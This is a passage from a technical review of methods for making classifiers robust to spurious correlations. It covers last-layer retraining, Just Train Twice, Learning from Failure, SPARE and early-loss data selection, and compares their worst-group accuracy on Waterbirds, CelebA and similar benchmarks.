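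Long training can spoil the last layer while leaving the features usable. Hill and colleagues took a CelebA network whose worst-group accuracy had collapsed under class weighting and retrained its last layer on class-balanced data. Its worst-group accuracy recovered to about the level of the best class-balanced training. A strong weight penalty can have the same effect. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, a penalty ten times stronger cut worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%, but retraining the last layer still brought it to 88.0%. The low scores of strongly penalised networks may therefore be a poor measure of their features.

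### The limits of retraining

Part of retraining's success comes from the balanced data it requires. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network pretrained on ImageNet, using the small balanced set instead of the training set, it reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that balanced groups might not be essential. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes, which requires no group labels, reached on average 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy. They also gained up to 17 points over class-balanced training by training the network on one part of the training set and retraining the last layer on the rest. They called this a "free lunch" because both parts had the same group imbalance.

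Hill and colleagues later found a simpler explanation. On CelebA and CivilComments, the class-balanced sampling had weakened the original networks, which left more room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced. Without such advantages, retraining didn't help. On MultiNLI, standard training on all the data beat every version of retraining without group labels that they tried.

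Retraining also reduces reliance on a shortcut but does not end it. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, the share of such test images that it classified by the background fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the networks susceptible to shortcuts.

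*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) instead changes the fixed features taken from another network before fitting a linear classifier to them. Whitening rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and all vary equally. Better robustness from whitening would be consistent with the linear model of Jain and colleagues, in which gradient descent learns the shortcut first because the inputs vary most in its direction.

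### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both accounts can be true of the same trained network. Its output for a training image could be the sum of a contribution from the bird, a larger one from the background and a third from details specific to that image. If the channels behind the third contribution were removed, the network would no longer fit some training counter-examples, but its output on new ones would not change. Retraining the last layer would give the bird more weight relative to the background, which would affect new counter-examples.

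Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence for this combination when they retrained last layers on balanced subsets of the training set instead of held-out data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% with the training data and 88.3% with the held-out data, although the training set has far more blond men than the validation set. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% when they left blond men out of the first stage and used them only for retraining, so the features were more useful when the network had been trained without blond men. The pattern was the same on MultiNLI and CivilComments, while on Waterbirds the two versions were about equal.

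Their explanation is that training changes the features of the counter-examples it uses. In plots of the Waterbirds features, counter-examples from the training set lay in a different region from new ones of the same kind only if the network had trained on them. A last layer fitted to the training examples therefore learns from features that new counter-examples don't have. This also means memorisation affects the earlier layers, as the layer-by-layer results of You and colleagues suggest.

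The accounts conflict over the cause of poor accuracy on minority groups. You et al. see memorisation as a key reason. But networks trained without any counter-examples were only 31.9% accurate on these groups in Waterbirds and 21.7% in CelebA, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% for networks that had seen counter-examples. Memorisation therefore can't be what makes a network adopt the shortcut. It could still explain why the last layer stays badly weighted when counter-examples are available, because memorised examples no longer produce a loss that would correct it.

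If so, limiting memorisation and retraining the last layer should each solve part of the problem. Nanfack and Belilovsky combined FairDropout with retraining on class-balanced data, and the combination beat either method alone on four of their five datasets. Its lead over the better of the two was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, and on CelebA and MultiNLI this is within the variation between runs.

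## Finding counter-examples from a network's early mistakes

Group DRO, balanced sampling by group and last-layer retraining all rely on people to mark which examples break the shortcut. Using a network's own training errors to find these counter-examples takes less human effort. The network learns the shortcut first, so it usually goes through a period when it classifies most majority examples correctly and most counter-examples incorrectly, as the one-epoch Waterbirds network did. These errors disappear once the network memorises the counter-examples. Memorisation-aware training avoids losing them by using held-out predictions, while the methods in this section mostly use predictions from early in training.

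### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues built the simplest of these methods:

1. Train a network in the standard way for T epochs.
2. Collect all the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set E.
3. Put *u* copies of each example in E, and one copy of every other example, into a new training set.
4. Train a second network on the new set.

The second network therefore minimises

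u · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) over examples in E + Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) over all other examples

Suppose the 1,000 images of cows and camels contain 50 counter-examples, and the first network makes the following errors. The last column assumes u = 20.

| T | Majority errors | Counter-example errors | Counter-examples as a share of the error set | Share of counter-examples caught | Counter-examples as a share of the new training set |
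|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 45 | 14% | 90% | 13% |
| 5 | 15 | 45 | 75% | 90% | 42% |
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 83% | 10% | 13% |

After one epoch, the network hasn't learned the background properly, so most of its errors are majority examples. No value of *u* can then raise the counter-examples' share of the new set above 14%. After 50 epochs, the network has memorised most of the counter-examples, so only five remain among its errors, though they make up a larger share of the errors than before. Setting *u* = 200 would raise the counter-examples' share of the new set to 48%, but almost all of those counter-examples would be copies of the same five photographs, which the second network could easily memorise.

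The best T depends on the other settings. Liu and colleagues used one or two epochs on CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments but 60 on Waterbirds, where they used a strong weight penalty and a learning rate a hundred times smaller than for standard training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high when T was between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

Across the four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over standard training, which closed three quarters of the gap between standard training and group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. But the gain on Waterbirds is in doubt, because it disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods themselves.

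### What the error set contained

The percentages that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds imply roughly these numbers of images:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (counter-examples) | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water (counter-examples) | 184 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |

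The error set contained about half of the counter-examples. Slightly more than half of its images were majority examples, nearly all of them waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class.

The method worked despite this mixture, probably because the new training set largely removes the link between background and label. In the original data, 85% of the birds on water and 2% of the birds on land are waterbirds. With *u* = 100, the value used on this dataset, the shares become about 67% and 56%. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. With the same *u*, this removal would leave waterbirds as only 13% of the birds on water but 56% of those on land, so the background would again predict the label, but with the association reversed.

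The method's accuracy seems to depend much less on which images it copies than on which groups they come from. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%.

Keeping the error set fixed did matter. When Liu and colleagues updated it from the second network's errors, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20 and 88.6% with updates every 50. They see the same weakness in an older method that trains on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds, and the examples it emphasised varied widely during training.

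### How much depends on labelled validation data

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for its training examples, but Liu and colleagues used labelled validation examples to choose T, *u*, the learning rate, the weight penalty and the final stopping point. When they chose these settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are worse than those of standard training tuned for the worst group.

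The labelled set can be small. The method still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) was enough. However, a validation set without the balanced backgrounds of Waterbirds would probably have to be larger. Someone also has to know what the shortcut is before labelling the groups.

### Training a biased network alongside

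*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks at the same time. One is deliberately biased towards the shortcut, and its failures determine which examples the other concentrates on.

"Learning from Failure" begins by showing that a correlated feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. In a version of Colored MNIST with ten colours, colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%. When the network was trained to name the digit, its loss on counter-examples rose at first and began to fall only once its loss on majority examples was close to zero.

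The biased network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the network gives the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a majority example with p = 0.95 keeps 96% of its usual gradient, while a counter-example with p = 0.05 keeps 12%. The network therefore learns little from counter-examples and relies more on the shortcut.

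The other network gives each example the weight

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

where ℓ_B is the biased network's loss on the example and ℓ_D is its own. If the biased network gives these two probabilities and the other network is still undecided, a majority example has a weight of 0.07 and a counter-example 0.81. The 50 counter-examples among the 1,000 cows and camels then have 38% of the total weight instead of 5%.

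On Colored MNIST, with colour matching the digit in 99% of training images, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on a test set where colour was unrelated to the digit. This was slightly above group DRO's 71.3%. When the biased network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 49.9%, so the whole gain depended on making that network more biased. The network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had partly learned the digits, so its mistakes identified the counter-examples less reliably.

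Learning from Failure doesn't need a stopping time for its biased network, but it does require tuning q. In tests by Liu and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, lower than Just Train Twice on both datasets. When it was tuned without group labels, these figures fell to 44.1% and 24.4%.

### Clustering early outputs

A network can classify a counter-example correctly but with much less confidence than it has on majority examples. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups examples by the network's outputs instead of its errors, using a method called SPARE ("separate early and resample").

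Their theory covers a network with one hidden layer trained on squared loss, which behaves almost like a linear model at first. Early in training, the core feature and the shortcut push the output in proportion to

core feature: ‖v_c‖² · n_c / n

shortcut: ‖v_s‖² · (n_same − n_other) / n

where ‖v_c‖ and ‖v_s‖ are the strengths of the two features, n_c is the number of examples in the class, and n_same and n_other count the examples with this shortcut value in the class it predicts and in the other class. For cows on grass, n_c/n is 0.5 and the shortcut's fraction is (475 − 25)/1,000 = 0.45. An example's score is the sum of the two terms when the shortcut is right and their difference when it is wrong:

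| ‖v_s‖² compared with ‖v_c‖² | Score of a majority example | Score of a counter-example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Twice as large | 1.40 | −0.40 |

A positive score means a correct answer. When the features are equally strong, a method that looks for errors finds none of the counter-examples, even though their scores are far from the majority's. Noise in real data would spread out the scores in both groups, and the theory requires the gap between the groups to be large compared with this noise.

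A second theorem describes the end of the nearly linear phase. If the shortcut's noise-to-signal ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output for majority examples, whose target is 1. The network therefore relies almost entirely on the shortcut on these examples.

SPARE trains a network for an epoch or two, then clusters its outputs within each class. It uses a standard measure of how well separated the clusters are to choose their number and how strongly to correct for their sizes. It then continues training, sampling small clusters more often. With a full correction, a cluster of 25 cows on sand supplies as many training examples as one of 475 cows on grass.

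Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Their Colored MNIST has five classes, and 99.5% of its examples belong to the majority. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car are shortcuts.

| Method | Training cost | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1× | 62.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% | 28.4% |
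| Learning from Failure | 2× | 78.0% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 5–6× | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 1× | 91.6% | 90.3% | 83.0% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 1× | 89.9% | 88.9% | 78.5% | 75.2% |

They criticise Just Train Twice for missing many counter-examples and having to compensate by making many copies of the few it finds. On CelebA, they found that its error set matched hair colour more closely than gender. Liu and colleagues' figures support this, since they imply that about three quarters of the error set were blond women, for whom the shortcut gives the right answer. On UrbanCars, copying a small set also strengthened whichever shortcut those images happened to contain. With T = 1, Just Train Twice's accuracy fell by 40.1 points when both the background and the object were misleading, compared with 8.9 points for SPARE.

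Better identification explains only part of SPARE's lead. Applying the copying step from Just Train Twice to SPARE's clusters gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.2% on Waterbirds. That is only 3.1 points above Just Train Twice itself, a difference within the variation between runs. Using SPARE's own sampling with the same clusters added another 5.4 points.

Yang and colleagues say that SPARE can work without group labels, but on the benchmark datasets they used labelled validation groups to choose the clustering epoch. They had few epochs to choose from, so this probably helped SPARE less than tuning helped Just Train Twice. A better test was a nine-class version of ImageNet with no known shortcut. They looked at the clusters from a few early epochs and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the effect. SPARE raised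 accuracy on the minority groups of frogs and insects, from 80.8% to 92.3% and from 91.7% to 92.9% respectively. Just Train Twice did equally well on the frogs but lowered accuracy on the insects to 75.0%, even though the new labels were available for tuning it.

### How fast the margins change

Fazla and Hashemi derive a similar early separation for cross-entropy. They treat the network as very wide, so that it is nearly linear in its weights, and its output as the sum of a core part and a shortcut part with strengths β_c and β_s. Let α be the majority's share of the data. As in the four-point linear model, all examples pull equally hard at the start, here with a strength of ½, and the counter-examples reduce the net pull on the shortcut to a fraction 2α − 1. An example's margin therefore starts to change at these rates:

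majority example: ½ · [β_c + (2α − 1)β_s]

counter-example: ½ · [β_c − (2α − 1)β_s]

The counter-examples' margin falls whenever (2α − 1)β_s is larger than β_c. At a 95% majority, the shortcut has to be about 11% stronger than the core feature for this to happen, but at a 60% majority it has to be five times as strong. With α = 0.95, β_c = 1 and β_s = 2, the margin changes at a rate of +1.40 for majority examples and −0.40 for counter-examples, as in the second row of the SPARE example. The loss on counter-examples then rises above its starting value of ln 2, or about 0.69, as Nam and colleagues observed.

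The rates also change. Let A = β_c² + (2α − 1)²β_cβ_s and B = (2α − 1)(β_cβ_s + β_s²). The initial acceleration of the margin is approximately −(A + B)/8 for majority examples and −(A − B)/8 for counter-examples. In the same example, these are −1.00 and +0.35, so the majority's margin grows more and more slowly, and the fall in the counter-examples' margin starts to slow. The theorem guarantees that the loss separates the two groups for some period, but not for any particular length of time.

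Fazla and Hashemi also let the strengths vary between examples. A counter-example with a very clear bird and a faint background can then have a rising margin from the start, so a method based on early errors would miss it.

### Keeping a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi use early losses to discard data instead of reweighting it. For each image, they use its average losses in the two networks, which are the background score and bird score described earlier. Earlier work had shown that such an average bounds the leave-one-out memorisation score, so it can serve as a substitute that takes less compute.

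The method splits the images into two clusters according to their losses in the background network. It first selects images at random from the high-loss cluster, which should contain the counter-examples. If there is room for more, it adds images from the other cluster, usually covering the whole range of bird scores. A new network then trains on the selection with standard training and balanced classes. UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars in which only the background is a shortcut. Worst-group accuracies were:

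| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 81.2% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 51.1% |
| Tenth selected by the method | 91.9% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Tenth selected with true group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 84.0% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The gain of 10.8 points on the worst group is slightly smaller than the 11.33% cited earlier from the paper's introduction. Selecting with true labels keeps the counter-examples and fills the remaining places with random majority examples. This did about as well on two of the datasets, which suggests that most of the benefit there came from removing majority examples, as in subsampling.

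The method uses no group labels, but the user has to decide how much data to keep. Keeping a tenth of the data suits Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B because counter-examples make up 5% of each dataset, so a selection that contains all of them is half counter-examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when Fazla and Hashemi kept 40% of the data and 83.5% when they kept 60%.

### Wrong labels and hard examples

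Like memorisation scores, early errors don't separate counter-examples from mislabelled examples or from examples that are hard for other reasons. Nam and colleagues compare the late learning of counter-examples to Arpit and colleagues' earlier finding that networks learn random labels late.

The formulas from Fazla and Hashemi imply that mislabelled images can look more like counter-examples than real counter-examples do. In a mislabelled majority image, both the core feature and the shortcut point away from the given label. If such images are few, their margin in the example above initially changes at a rate of −1.40, compared with −0.40 for a true counter-example. A method that ranks examples by early loss would therefore place these mislabelled images ahead of true counter-examples.

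Suppose 20 of the 950 majority images of cows and camels have wrong labels, and the first network misclassifies all of them at T = 5 in addition to its other errors. With u = 20, Just Train Twice would raise their share of the training data from 2% to 16%. The problem is worse when counter-examples are rarer. In CelebA, where 0.85% of the training images show blond men, a 1% labelling error rate would produce more wrong labels than there are images of blond men. The main experiments on all four methods use each dataset's own labels without adding errors, so they don't measure how much damage wrong labels would do.

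There is better evidence on hard examples. On MultiNLI, figures from Liu and colleagues imply that the error set contained about 30% of the training data. The worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the whole training set, and MultiNLI had the smallest gain of the four datasets. Fazla and Hashemi tested selecting the tenth of images with the largest early errors. This worked on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%, but reached only 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, well below the result for a random tenth. UrbanCars-B has 400 counter-examples, so at least half of the 800 selected images must have been hard majority examples.

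The swap experiment on Waterbirds partly addresses the concern about hard examples. If the method works by changing the proportions of the groups, some unnecessary copies do little harm. The experiment is less reassuring about wrong labels, because copying mislabelled examples teaches the network something false. A labelled validation set offers some protection. If it is large enough, it would reveal when copying does harm, and setting u = 1 reduces the method to standard training.

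SPARE's clustering could in principle separate wrong labels from counter-examples. In the example with equally strong features, a mislabelled majority image would score −0.95 and a true counter-example would score 0.05. But if the mislabelled images formed their own cluster, SPARE would sample them more often because that cluster would be small.

The two scores used by Fazla and Hashemi are more promising. A clear photograph of a cow on sand should have a high loss only in the network that relies on the background, whereas a camel on sand mislabelled "cow" should have a high loss in both networks. The second score seems to measure how hard the bird is to recognise. For the 100 Waterbirds images where this score was highest, it closely matched the score from a network trained on birds without backgrounds (cosine similarity 0.918). However, the method does not use this score when it selects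 images from the high-loss cluster, so it would probably keep many of the mislabelled ones.
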